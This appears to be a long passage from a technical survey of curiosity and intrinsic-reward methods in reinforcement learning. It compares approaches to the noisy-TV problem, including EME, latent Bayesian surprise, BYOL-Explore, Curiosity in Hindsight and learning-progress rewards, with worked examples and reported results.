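Agents using this method learned six simulated robot-arm tasks from images faster than agents using the other methods tested, with three runs per task. Adding the new embedding to the Intrinsic Curiosity Module also improved that module's results, which is more direct evidence that the embedding helps.

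In seven mazes without task reward, the method visited the largest share of the map, averaged over ten runs per maze. In one square maze it covered 87%, compared with 54% for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. But the agent received its true coordinates in these mazes, so the results do not test the learned image encoder. The bonus has the form γΦ(x') − Φ(x), where Φ measures distance from an average of recent experience. If Φ were fixed and the task never ended, the discounted bonuses would add up to −Φ(x_0) whatever the agent did. The extra exploration must therefore depend on something else, such as changes in Φ during training or the way episodes end.

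Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Effective Metric-Based Exploration Bonus*, criticise an earlier method of this kind, LIBERTY, which *Efficient Potential-based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Inverse Dynamic Bisimulation Metric* introduced. They show that its shortcuts for estimating W and the reward differences weaken the guaranteed link between distance and expected future reward. Their replacement, EME, drops the Wasserstein distance and adds a comparison of the agent's own behaviour:

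d(s_i, s_j) = |r_i − r_j| + γ E[d(s_i', s_j')] + γ KL(π_i || π_j)

π_i is the agent's distribution over actions in state s_i, and the expectation is over the next states. The agent earns the distance between each state and the next, multiplied by a factor that rises where several reward predictors disagree. On this definition, two places can differ without any reward if the agent acts differently in them. A flickering screen adds nothing through the last term if the policy ignores it.

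The last term depends on what the agent has already learned. For an untrained robot that chooses its actions at random everywhere, the term is zero between any two places, so it doesn't count the room behind the door as different. If the robot later goes forward 90% of the time in the corridor and 50% of the time at the door, and otherwise turns, the KL divergence between the two places is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. EME's measure is therefore not a true distance, which would be the same in both directions.

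Wang and colleagues compared the methods in three kinds of grid world, with and without blocks that changed colour at every step. The average results over five runs were:

| Method | Rooms | Rooms, noisy | Key corridor | Key corridor, noisy | Blocked maze | Blocked maze, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| NovelD | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
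| E3B | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| LIBERTY | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| EME | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

EME held up best in the table, but noise did not always ruin counting. RIDE and NovelD, which both count observations, kept most of their scores in five of their six noisy cases combined. E3B lost more, despite its inverse dynamics features. The counting methods may have kept their scores because the noisy blocks were often out of the agent's view.

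EME did much worse when *Beyond Noisy-TVs* later tested it with a different kind of noise, in which certain actions replaced the true observation with a random one. EME's coverage of a simple car-driving task fell from 89% to 32%, and its score in *Space Invaders*, the best of any method without noise, fell to zero. A reward based on temporal distance, roughly how many steps separate two observations, fell from 82% to 54% coverage in the driving task. The paper proposes a competing method, but its tests show that a reward can resist noise the agent cannot influence and still do much worse when the agent's own actions trigger the noise.

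EME can also run on top of another encoder. Wang and colleagues found that inverse dynamics and bisimulation encoders made it perform worse, because their compact features soon made all states look alike and the bonus shrank to almost nothing. An embedding can therefore discard too many differences for a reward that depends on differences between neighbouring states. Random features gave less stable results.

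### Descriptions and pretrained features

A designer can also derive an embedding from people's descriptions or take one from a model trained on other data. An encoder trained to name objects in photographs might make a new chair in the lobby stand out, yet give an open and a closed door almost the same features because both have the label "door". The robot would then look for new kinds of object and neglect the lever.

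*Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) adds a second NovelD bonus, computed from a written description of the current state. This bonus has its own distillation network and is given only when a description first appears in an episode. The method keeps the original bonus because descriptions can be rare and the agent needs an incentive to explore between them. Using only the language bonus, or feeding the description and the state into a single novelty network, gave worse results. This agrees with the MiniHack finding that messages guide an agent well through events that someone has described but poorly through empty rooms.

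A system can also include a pretrained model without using that model's features to measure novelty. Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, trained agents to explore Game Boy games with the reward

r = 1 − max_i cos(z, z_i)

where z is a random linear projection of the screen's pixels and z_i are the projections of screens in memory. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, came in only afterwards, to describe the most rewarding sequences and turn them into written guides for playing the games.

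This reward favours changes that cover a lot of the screen. A Game Boy screen has 160 by 144 pixels. If a black figure of 16 by 16 pixels appears on a white screen, the novelty is about 0.006, ignoring the small error from the projection. If half the screen turns black, it is 0.29, about 50 times as much. Ashok and colleagues found that agents often learned one route to a single highly rewarded change, such as entering a new map. To get more variety, the researchers trained further generations of agents whose memories already held the screens that earlier generations had seen.

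The guides raised the share of tasks completed by 22% on some games and lowered it by 30% in the worst case. The vision-language model could interpret only the sequences that the pixel-based reward had selected, so it could miss a small but important event. But these results measure the whole procedure and do not separate the effects of poor exploration from those of poor guides.

### Novelty in a language model's hidden states

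Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use a pretrained model's features. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each token its last layer computes a long vector called the hidden state. They averaged these vectors over a whole answer, reduced the average to 512 numbers by random projection, and applied the same elliptical formula as E3B. Averaging over all the tokens was more than twice as sample-efficient as using the vector from either of the last two tokens alone.

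They first tested the bonus without any training. The model wrote a large pool of answers to a question, and they repeatedly picked the answer with the largest bonus given those already picked. A checker then marked the picks until it found a correct one. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved checking efficiency by more than 50% over random picks on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. The method reduces checking but not computation, because the model still has to write the whole pool.

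In a test with protein sequences, the average number of checks fell from 240.3 to 6.7. The checks used a second model's predictions of protein structure, so laboratory tests might give a different result.

During training, Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to the reward for a correct answer. They included the answer being scored in C, which keeps the bonus between 0 and 1. Suppose seven of eight answers take an algebraic approach and the eighth takes a geometric one, and each approach has its own one-hot feature vector. With a small λ, each algebraic answer earns a bonus of about 0.14 and the geometric answer earns about 1, whether or not it is right, because correctness affects only the separate reward.

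On the AIME 2024 competition problems, a model trained with the bonus was as likely to produce at least one correct answer in 80 attempts as a model trained without it was in 256. On another set of problems, the answers of the model trained with the bonus also tended to be less probable under the original model, which suggests that training did more than make the original model's usual answers more frequent.

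Whether an idea counts as new here depends on what the model learned to represent from its training text. The bonus encourages different proofs if the model's features separate methods of proof, but if they mostly separate writing styles, the same answer in a different style can count as new. Tuyls and colleagues found that stronger models benefited more, while the weakest gained nothing or did worse. This result is consistent with their expectation that weaker models would have worse representations, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

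The bonus also failed to help when Tuyls and colleagues made word sampling much more random. They suspect that incoherent answers look novel in the hidden states but are no more likely to be correct. If so, the bonus rewards incoherent text in the same way that a curiosity reward can favor static on the lobby screen.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) optionally adds the same bonus, with each answer represented by 256 numbers, in domains where no program can check whether an answer is right. Unusual nonsense may be harder to screen out in these domains, because the bonus is weighed against a judgement of quality rather than a definite check of correctness.

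## Curiosity about the inferred hidden state

No single camera image shows whether the office door is latched, but the robot can infer it from what it has seen and done. Such an estimate is usually a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and changes with every observation. Some curiosity methods compute their reward from this belief or make predictions from the memory used to form it.

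### Identical rooms and different lamps

Suppose two storerooms on different floors look identical. Upstairs a lever opens a cupboard, and downstairs the same kind of lever does nothing. A forward model that receives only the current embedding must make the same forecast in both rooms. If the robot visits them equally often, the model's best forecast is 0.5, and pulling either lever gives a reward of 0.25 indefinitely. If the model also receives a memory of the lift ride, it can forecast 1 upstairs and 0 downstairs, and the reward fades.

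Memory affects novelty rewards too. After a long stay upstairs, a robot that counts embeddings treats the downstairs room as familiar, while one that counts estimated states still gets a novelty reward for entering it.

Now suppose a caretaker latches the door on half of all mornings, chosen at random. Two lamps hang around a corner. The green one is lit whenever the door is latched, and the red one blinks at random. Before it turns the corner, the robot can do no better than forecast 0.5 for each lamp, so its first glance at either gives a squared pixel error of 0.25. The change in its belief about the latch does differ between the lamps:

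gain = KL(b' || b) = Σ_s b'(s) log [b'(s) / b(s)]

Here b is the belief before the glance and b' is the belief after it. The green lamp moves the probability that the door is latched from 0.5 to 0 or 1, a gain of one bit. The red lamp leaves it at 0.5, so the gain is zero. If the green lamp were right only 90% of the time, it would still give 0.53 bits on average.

A real robot has no list of hidden states, so it learns a vector of latent variables, z, which a network infers from observations, and it holds a belief about z. Whether the red lamp produces a reward depends on whether z encodes it.

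### Latent Bayesian surprise

Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, used a latent vector that describes a single transition. A prior network forecasts a distribution for z from the current observation x and the action a. A posterior network revises that distribution after seeing the next observation x', and a decoder rebuilds x' from z. Training maximises

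E_q[log p(x' | z)] − β KL(q(z | x, a, x') || p(z | x, a))

The same KL divergence is the agent's reward. The networks are trained to minimize it, while the policy is trained to reach transitions where it is still large. Comparing two distributions over z takes much less computation than VIME's reward, which requires updating the model for every transition.

This objective does not guarantee that z leaves out noise, because the decoder has to rebuild all of x'. A simple case with normal distributions shows the trade-off. Suppose a noise pixel has variance v, the decoder assumes an error variance of σ², and z records the pixel accurately enough to leave an error D. The pixel then adds D/(2σ²) to the reconstruction loss and β × ½ log(v/D) to the penalty. The sum is smallest at D = βσ². If v is below that value, z ignores the pixel and the reward for it is zero. If v is above it, every new frame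 gives an average reward of

½ log [v / (βσ²)]

With v = 1, β = 1 and σ² = 0.1, this reward is 1.66 bits per pixel, or 166 bits for each frame of a 100-pixel screen, and it never fades. Raising σ² to 1 removes the reward. But a door that occupies one pixel with a variance of 0.25 then disappears from z too, unless something else in the training favours keeping it.

Mazzaglia and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits to test how randomness affects the reward. A picture of a zero always led to a picture of a one, and a one led to a random digit from two to nine. An agent that has learned these rules should get equally little reward from both transitions. Under latent Bayesian surprise, the average rewards for the two became nearly equal, but the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation kept giving more for the random transition. If z had recorded which of the eight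 digits appeared, that could have added three bits to that transition's reward. Either z recorded little about which digit appeared, or it recorded so much about the handwriting in every picture that three bits made little difference.

They also added a remote control to *Mountain Car*, a simple driving task. The remote was an extra action that replaced an added sensor reading with a random number. In one version the car froze during a press, and in the other it kept rolling without power. The table gives the percentage of position and velocity combinations that each agent visited, averaged over eight runs.

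| Reward | No noise | Car freezes | Car rolls on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 92 | 82 | 87 |
| Disagreement among several forward models | 91 | 69 | 77 |
| VIME | 90 | 69 | 84 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 92 | 29 | 17 |
| Random network distillation | 67 | 31 | 28 |

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module lost the most performance here, as expected, since it uses inverse dynamics features and the agent's own action triggers the noise. Latent Bayesian surprise resisted the noise best. However, the agent in *Mountain Car* observes its full position and velocity, and z covers only one step, so the experiment shows resistance to noise but does not test the use of memory.

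Latent Bayesian surprise had the best average final score in five of nine video games. For the game experiments, Mazzaglia and colleagues first passed each image through a fixed random network and had the decoder reconstruct that network's output, so the surprise about z still depended on an ordinary embedding of the image.

### A maze with flickering walls

*Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) extended the idea to agents with memory. A recurrent network summarizes the past in a vector h, which it updates at each step. The prior for z_t depends on the previous summary and action, and the posterior also depends on the new observation x_t. The next summary combines the old one with z_t. The reward, called hidden-state curiosity, is the divergence between the posterior and the prior.

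Their model also differs from latent Bayesian surprise in its training target. The posterior for z_t receives x_t, but the decoder has to predict the next observation, x_{t+1}. A random colour that lasts for one step doesn't help predict the next image. Recording it in z_t would only add to the penalty, so training favours leaving it out.

The agent was a simulated duck that saw 8-by-8-pixel images that included colour and distance. In a T-shaped maze, an easily reached exit on the left gave a reward of 1. An exit on the right, farther away and behind an obstacle, gave 0 or 10 with equal chance. In half the experiments, the walls near the left exit changed colour at random on every step. Tinker and colleagues trained 360 agents of each type. The intrinsic rewards were added to the maze's rewards.

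Agents with prediction-error curiosity chose the better exit significantly less often when the walls flickered, while agents with hidden-state curiosity did no worse. The prediction-error agents also had a bonus for random action, and some of them only went in circles by the changing walls.

The large number of agents makes this good evidence about flicker, but two details limit how far it extends. Tinker and colleagues restricted the hidden-state reward to between 0 and 1, which limits the reward an agent can get from any noisy place. The colours also changed at every step, and this training target makes that kind of noise the easiest to ignore. The office robot's remote control is a harder case because each of its ten pictures stays until the next press, so z has to record the picture to predict the next image. Each press then changes the belief by log 10, or about 3.3 bits, and without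 the cap this reward would never fade.

### Watching a hidden state and controlling it

As an agent learns the rules of its world, it runs out of information to gain about its model's parameters, but it may keep gaining information about the state, because the state keeps changing. If the caretaker resets the latch at random every hour, the green lamp gives the robot one bit of information every hour, however well the robot understands the building.

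In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues compared this kind of reward with several that favour a stable belief. In one of their worlds, coloured particles move around a busy room next to an empty one. The agent sees only a small area around it and can stop a particle by tagging it. An agent that minimises surprise in its observations can hide in the empty room, where nothing happens. A belief about an unseen particle still spreads out over the places the particle might be, which can give an agent rewarded for a stable belief a reason to find the particle and stop it.

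Their main reward, IC2, is

r_t = −KL(q_t || q̄)

where q_t is the current belief about the latent state and q̄ is the average of the beliefs so far in the episode. The reward is highest when the current belief matches that average. It does not penalise uncertainty as such, since a belief that always stayed at 0.5 for the latch would get the maximum of zero. A related reward, niche creation, does penalise it. That reward is the average of log q̄ under the current belief, which comes to −1 bit in the same case.

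| Reward | Particles stopped | Particles in view | Monsters killed in *Doom* |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 66% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 46% | 10.0 |
| Low entropy of the current belief | 6% | 1% | 7.2 |
| Information gain about the state | 0% | 55% | 0.2 |
| Low surprise in observations | 25% | 27% | 7.6 |
| None (random actions) | 61% | 28% | 14.2 |

The *Doom* column comes from an arena where monsters approach an agent that can only turn and shoot. Each method had three training runs.

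Information gain about the state is essentially the same quantity as hidden-state curiosity. Agents with this reward left all the particles moving, whereas random actions stopped most of them. In *Doom*, one turned until a monster came close and then kept it in view. Rhinehart and colleagues attribute this to the monster's random motion, which keeps supplying new information. An agent with a belief-based reward can therefore ignore flicker that doesn't affect the hidden state and still fixate on randomness in the state itself. Whether this is a trap depends on the designer's aim, since tracking a monster is often useful.

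IC2 worked much better for control, but it also relied on curiosity, because an agent has no reason to look for particles that its model does not represent. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate exploratory policy to collect data where the model was poor, and used the data to improve the model for both policies.

### Predicting a slowly changing copy of the encoder

An agent can also use memory to make its forecast while still measuring the error in an embedding of single observations. The agent in *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) does this with two recurrent networks. The first summarizes the embeddings and actions so far. The second starts from that summary, receives only the actions taken after that point, and forecasts the embedding of each future observation up to K steps ahead.

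A separate target encoder supplies the embeddings that the agent has to forecast. Its weights, φ, slowly follow the weights θ of the encoder in training:

φ ← αφ + (1 − α)θ

With α = 0.99, half of the original weights' contribution remains after 69 training steps. The loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the target after both vectors are scaled to length one. No gradient flows through the target, so the learner cannot directly lower its loss by making the target easier to predict. The intrinsic reward for a new observation is the sum of the losses of all earlier forecasts of it. The same loss therefore trains the representation and the world model and provides the agent's curiosity signal.

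In the identical storerooms, this agent can use its history to make different forecasts about the levers. But the targets are the same for both rooms as long as the images are the same. The agent gets no reward for discovering which floor it is on unless the discovery leads to an image it failed to forecast.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on ten Atari games that are hard to explore, and included the game's points in the reward. With each game's score capped at human level, the method's average score came close to that level, and it beat random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. It performed much worse when the target encoder kept its random initial weights. Burda and colleagues had good results with random features, but their agents received no points and they did not test this kind of learned target, so the two findings need not conflict.

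On Atari, forecasting one step ahead did slightly better than forecasting eight, so memory was not the main reason for the success there. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the games showing nearly everything on the screen. They also used eight tasks in 3D rooms, where the agent sees only what is in front of it and has to handle objects in the right order. A single agent with this reward reached human-level performance on most of these tasks, while earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make much progress.

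The reward is still a prediction error, so an agent can keep earning reward from random changes that the target encoder preserves. Jarrett and colleagues built a modified version, BYOL-Hindsight, to address this.

### Features learned from what comes later

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, trained features to match each moment with its future. Their method, C-TeC, encodes the current state and action as φ(s, a) and a later state s_f from the same recording as ψ(s_f). They vary the delay at random, with long delays less likely than short ones. Contrastive training pulls matching pairs together and pushes pairs from unrelated moments apart. The intrinsic reward is the distance

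r = ||φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)||

If the features capture these relationships perfectly, the average reward corresponds to

−KL(p(s_f | s, a) || p(s_f))

where p(s_f) covers all the futures in the agent's recordings. Suppose the robot has spent equal time in four offices. In a dead end from which it always stays in the same office, the divergence is two bits and the reward is −2. At a junction from which it reaches all four equally often, the reward is zero, so the robot prefers the junction.

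This formula would not by itself send the robot into a new room. An action that always leads to a room making up 1% of the recordings earns a reward of about −6.6 bits. Mohamed and colleagues say that the ideal reward favours places that the agent has visited but that are distant in time. They add that the learned features only approximate the formula, and that errors in those features raise the reward where the agent cannot yet match a moment with its future. Some of the push towards unfamiliar places must come from those errors.

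Static on a screen does not help match a moment with its future if each frame is drawn independently from the same distribution, so the features can leave it out. Mohamed and colleagues report that the noise did not affect the agent's performance in a noisy TV environment.

That argument does not apply to a picture that stays on the screen. If a robot leaves the remote control alone, it can predict which of ten pictures it will see next, and the ideal formula reduces its reward by 3.3 bits. Pressing the button makes all ten equally likely and avoids that reduction, so it earns the robot more reward as long as the features retain information about the picture.

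C-TeC also does not estimate a hidden state unless the designer adds memory. Without it, two identical images with the same action get the same φ, regardless of what the robot did before.

### Twenty-four rewards in a shared world model

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards inside Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a world model and train their policies on imagined experience. Nine of the rewards are classed as curiosity, which here includes random network distillation and Never Give Up. Four reward entropy, meaning a wide spread of visited states. Eleven reward competency, meaning that the agent's choices have distinguishable results.

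Dreamer's state has a memory vector h_t and a random part z_t, which the model infers from the current observation. All 24 rewards use h_t as their input, some after a further embedding. Keller and colleagues blocked the rewards' training signals from reaching the world model, so a reward could change the model only through the experience it led the agent to collect. They trained the model in three ways:

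| World model | What the state has to match | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | The current observation, by reconstruction | Best results in Craftax with curiosity and entropy rewards; strong transfer from images |
| NE-Dreamer | The embedding of the next observation | Better than DreamerV3 for competency rewards in Craftax |
| R2-Dreamer | The embedding of the current observation | Strong transfer from joint sensors; also better than DreamerV3 for competency rewards in Craftax |

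The broadest test used only DreamerV3 and covered 25 simulated control tasks, with sensors in the body's joints instead of a camera. The researchers compared all three world models in a smaller set of experiments on a walking robot called Walker, with either joint sensors or camera images, and on Craftax, a game of gathering resources and making tools.

Keller and colleagues had agents explore for a million steps in each control task, or five million in Craftax. A separate policy then learned the task inside the world model, using the task rewards recorded during exploration but without further practice in the environment. They compared its score with that of an agent trained on the task from the start. On the control tasks, many intrinsic rewards produced policies that matched this reference. On Craftax from images, the best agent reached 51%.

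Curiosity with observation reconstruction had the strongest overall profile. Keller and colleagues ranked the 24 rewards within each world model across six settings, converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged the top four rewards in each family. Curiosity scored 83 and entropy 65, both with DreamerV3, while competency scored 53 with NE-Dreamer. The top four rewards and the best world model were chosen from the same results used to calculate these averages, and four of the six settings used Walker. Because the rewards were ranked within each world model, the ranks can't be used to compare scores between world models. The evidence for reconstruction comes from the direct comparisons, which varied by setting.

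Keller and colleagues add that they compared whole representation strategies "rather than an isolated loss ablation". The three world models had different auxiliary networks and weighted their losses differently, so a difference in their results does not measure the effect of reconstruction alone.

They also let agents practise a task after exploring, keeping the world model and the recorded experience but training a new task policy from scratch. In Craftax, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, compared with 5.9 for an agent that had not explored. The agent that had not explored needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. The other agent had also spent five million steps exploring, so it used more steps in total for a single task. The shorter practice is useful if exploration takes few resources or if one world model is used for many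 tasks.

With images, Walker agents adapted better after longer training inside the fixed world model, while Craftax agents adapted worse. The researchers suspect that the Craftax model simulated familiar situations well but represented the steps needed for further progress poorly, so a policy trained longer in it specialized in those familiar situations.

An extra embedding on top of h_t often did not help. Across nine combinations of world model and setting, plain prediction error in h_t improved scores after practice by 17.7% of the reference on average. The gain was 12.8% with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's learned features and 0.8% with C-TeC's. Random network distillation gained 20.1% and Never Give Up 23.8%. Keller and colleagues warn that the methods also differ in their estimators and settings. Their version of C-TeC, for example, could look ahead at most 15 steps, the length of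 an imagined sequence.

### Why reconstructing images can help

Agents did badly when Burda and colleagues rewarded them for errors in predicted pixels. DreamerV3 also learns from pixel errors when its input is an image, yet it gave some of the best results. The difference is that in DreamerV3 a pixel error, such as a blurred reconstruction of a wall, adds to the decoder's loss, which trains the encoder and the memory, but doesn't add to the agent's intrinsic reward.

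In Dreamer, the new memory is a function of the old memory, the random part and the action:

h_{t+1} = F(h_t, z_t, a_t)

The plain prediction-error reward compares h_{t+1} with a forecast made from h_t and a_t. An image can therefore add to the reward only through what z_t records and F carries into memory. If z_t leaves out the static on a 100-pixel screen, the static adds nothing to the reward, even though the decoder's squared error stays at 100 for every frame.

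Reconstruction also trains the model to keep details that other training signals miss, such as the bright patch that Pendharkar's inverse dynamics features lost. A state that includes such details can be useful for tasks nobody had specified during exploration.

Reconstruction can keep noise for the same reason. Keller and colleagues did not add a noisy screen to any of their environments, so their results do not show whether the memory would have left it out. Reconstruction can also miss a small but useful detail. In a 64-by-64-pixel image, the green lamp could be one pixel in 4,096, so its share of the reconstruction loss is tiny. Recording the lamp reduces the loss more if it also helps to predict a door that fills much of a later image, but the robot first has to look at the lamp and then try the door often enough for the model to learn the connection.

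## Removing unlearnable surprise without changing the embedding

An encoder that drops the lobby screen must do so before the robot knows whether the screen matters. Some researchers instead keep the embedding and change how the agent measures surprise. The features can then include the screen, the door and the lamp, and the agent estimates from experience which of its prediction errors more data would remove. If the estimate is good, the agent gets no lasting reward from static, even when it predicts raw pixels.

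### Subtracting the predicted variance

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, estimated the noise and subtracted it. Their forward model has two outputs for each feature of the next observation, a forecast μ and a variance v. For each feature, training minimises

(x' − μ)² / v + λ log v

and the agent's reward is

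r = ||x' − μ||² − η Σ v

where η sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract. Raising v lowers the first term of the loss but raises the second, so a large v pays off only where errors are large. For a screen that is lit half the time, with λ and η both 1, μ settles at 0.5 and v at 0.25. The squared error is also 0.25, so the reward is zero.

However, v can grow to match any error, whatever its cause. For a squared error e², the loss is lowest at v = e²/λ. If the forecast for the lever is still 0.5, the best v is again 0.25, and the reward for pulling the lever is zero even though the robot has learned nothing about it. The lever therefore attracts the robot only while v is smaller than the squared error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their method is not guaranteed to subtract the noise cleanly, and that its variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar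 places, which is where a curious agent most needs them.

They tested the method in grid worlds of four and six rooms, where one action replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. Agents rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer states when this action was available, while agents with variance subtraction visited almost as many as before. Random network distillation also failed when the noise was present.

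In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, the agent had an extra action that displayed a random photograph. Variance subtraction on pixels beat every other method tested when that action was available, but random network distillation and curiosity over inverse dynamics features both did better than it when the action was removed. Subtracting the noise from pixel errors therefore did not make pixels a good space for curiosity.

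### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models on the same experience. Each model started from different random weights and learned from its own random resample of the data. The reward is the variance of their forecasts:

r = average over i of ||f_i(x, a) − f̄(x, a)||²

where f̄ is the average forecast. In front of the flickering screen, all five models converge on 0.5 and the reward disappears. At the lever, their forecasts differ until they have seen enough pulls to agree that the door will open. In terms of the split into noise, bias and variance, this reward targets the variance directly.

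The formula does not include the next observation x', so the agent can compute the reward before it acts. Pathak and colleagues used this to adjust a policy by following the gradient of the reward instead of by trial and error, and applied the method to a real robot arm.

Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, extends the idea to planning. Caron and colleagues group it with methods that estimate information gain, mostly with ensembles of models, and plan over longer horizons. A robot that plans this way can head for a distant lever because it predicts that its models will disagree there, without first reaching it by chance.

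Disagreement between the models takes time to disappear when there are many noisy features. Suppose each model estimates the average brightness of each of the 100 static pixels from its own resample of n frames. The variance of the models' forecasts, summed over the pixels, is then roughly 100/n. The door forecasts lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 0.25, and the screen remains more rewarding than the lever for about 400 frames. An embedding that excludes the screen would avoid this delay.

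Using several models also requires more parameters than using one. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists 26.47 million for a disagreement ensemble and 2.65 million for a single forward model. The models may also agree because they all make the same mistake. Jarrett and colleagues point out that large models often converge on the same outputs too early.

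The evidence on noise is mixed. Pathak and colleagues found that disagreement matched or slightly outperformed earlier methods in most cases in ordinary Atari games. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that disagreement resisted the noise in the grid worlds with random numbers, but they concluded from all their experiments that ensembles do not resist noise reliably.

### Explaining an outcome in hindsight

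Jarrett and colleagues illustrate their method, Curiosity in Hindsight, with the example of someone who bets that a hidden die shows six and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but the bettor can deduce afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. Given that fact and the rules of the game, the loss was certain. A bettor who did not know the rules could not make this deduction or use it to explain the loss. So one way to test whether an agent understands a transition is to check whether it can explain the outcome once it knows the result of the random event.

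To apply this test, they write the next observation as x' = f(x, a, z), where z contains all the randomness. The agent cannot see z, so it learns to infer it:

1. After each transition, a generator network receives x, a and x' and produces a vector z.
2. A reconstructor network receives x, a and z and tries to produce x'. Its squared error is the reconstruction term.
3. A critic network estimates how much z reveals about x and a. This is the invariance term, log [p(z | x, a) / p(z)].
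4. The reward is the reconstruction term divided by a constant λ, plus the invariance term.

The generator and reconstructor learn to reduce this sum, and the policy learns to reach transitions where it is still large. The critic learns contrastively, by trying to distinguish the z that belongs to a given x and a from vectors taken from other transitions.

Without the invariance term, the generator could copy x' into z. The reconstruction error would then be zero everywhere, and the robot would have no reason to explore. Suppose the robot pulls the lever half the time, the door opens exactly when it does, and z records whether the door opened. The value "opened" has probability 1 after a pull but one half over all transitions, so the invariance term is log 2, or one bit. Once the reconstructor has learned what the lever does, z can omit whether the door opened, and both terms fall to zero.

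With the remote control, by contrast, z can record which picture a press draws. The draw is independent of everything that came before, so recording it does not reduce invariance, and the reconstructor can use it to produce the right picture. The reward for pressing the button therefore fades, even though the next picture remains unpredictable.

Jarrett and colleagues added this mechanism to BYOL-Explore, which predicts the output of a slowly changing copy of its encoder. In a small maze, they measured how many of four markers the agent touched. When the blocks in its way moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got past the second marker. When one action filled the view with random pixels, it chose that action repeatedly. The hindsight version did as well with either kind of noise as without any.

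*Montezuma's Revenge* was a harder test. As in the tests of random network distillation, the emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action ("sticky actions"). Each agent trained for 3 million learner steps, with three runs per method, and was scored by the number of different rooms it discovered. With only intrinsic reward, BYOL-Explore made no progress, and adding the game's points helped only slightly. The hindsight version found most of the rooms with or without the points. Without sticky actions, the two methods did equally well, so the added networks didn't hurt performance when there was no noise to remove.

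The contrast in *Montezuma's Revenge* is large enough to be convincing with three runs. Most results on the ten hardest Atari games agree with it, but each comes from a single run.

### Rewarding learning progress

*Beyond Noisy-TVs*, by Hou, An and Du, returns to Schmidhuber's proposal to reward improvement. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates the forward model at regular intervals and compares its errors before and after. Let ε be the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error on the latest observation. A second network, the error model g, learns from stored errors to predict what the previous version's log error would be for the same observation and action. The reward is

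r = g(x, a) − ε

For static, the expected error is the same before and after the update, so the average reward is zero. For the lever, suppose each update halves the gap between the forecast and the truth. The squared error then falls to a quarter of its previous value, so the reward is log 4, about 1.39. Because of the logarithm, doubling every feature adds the same constant to g and ε, which leaves the reward unchanged.

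A simpler design would keep the old model and test it on the same observation. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* argues against this because a single comparison can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. Predicting the expected error averages out this chance variation.

The paper supports the reward with a theorem: r is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant, and one is zero exactly when the other is. This depends on several assumptions:

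- The noise is normally distributed, independent, and has the same variance everywhere.
- The probability of the data depends on the model's parameters only through the mean squared error, and its logarithm falls in proportion to the logarithm of that error.
- The updated model fits the data at least as well as the average model under the agent's revised beliefs.
- Different mean squared errors give different probabilities, so that a reward of zero implies no information gain.

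The assumption of equal noise everywhere excludes the noisy TV, whose noise is confined to one place or one action. The theorem also averages the earlier error over all models the agent considered possible beforehand, while the algorithm uses the errors of one previous network. The paper calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality only makes it an upper bound, up to the constant, so a transition with a larger reward could still yield less information. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

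The first test used handwritten digits, much like the test by Mazzaglia and colleagues, except that a zero always led to the same image. The rewards for the predictable and the random transitions stayed close together and reached zero after about 150 steps. With variance subtraction, the rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed until then. A reward based on temporal distance stayed higher for the random digits.

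The second test used a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, which agents saw as images of 160 by 120 pixels. Each method had ten runs. Agents using learning progress visited 1,434 positions on average when the middle room had a wall of random pixels, and 1,340 when a random photograph appeared each time they stood idle. Both were the best results for those conditions. In the maze without noise, the temporal-distance reward led with 1,276, and the published averages imply about 1,269 for learning progress, so learning progress led only in the noisy conditions.

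The Atari tests added two idle actions that displayed random photographs as noise, and the agents received the game's points in addition to intrinsic reward. The learning-progress agent had the best score in four of six comparisons. The noise lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and made almost no difference in *Ms. Pac-Man*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning-progress agent earned points within 20 million steps, compared with about 50 million for random network distillation.

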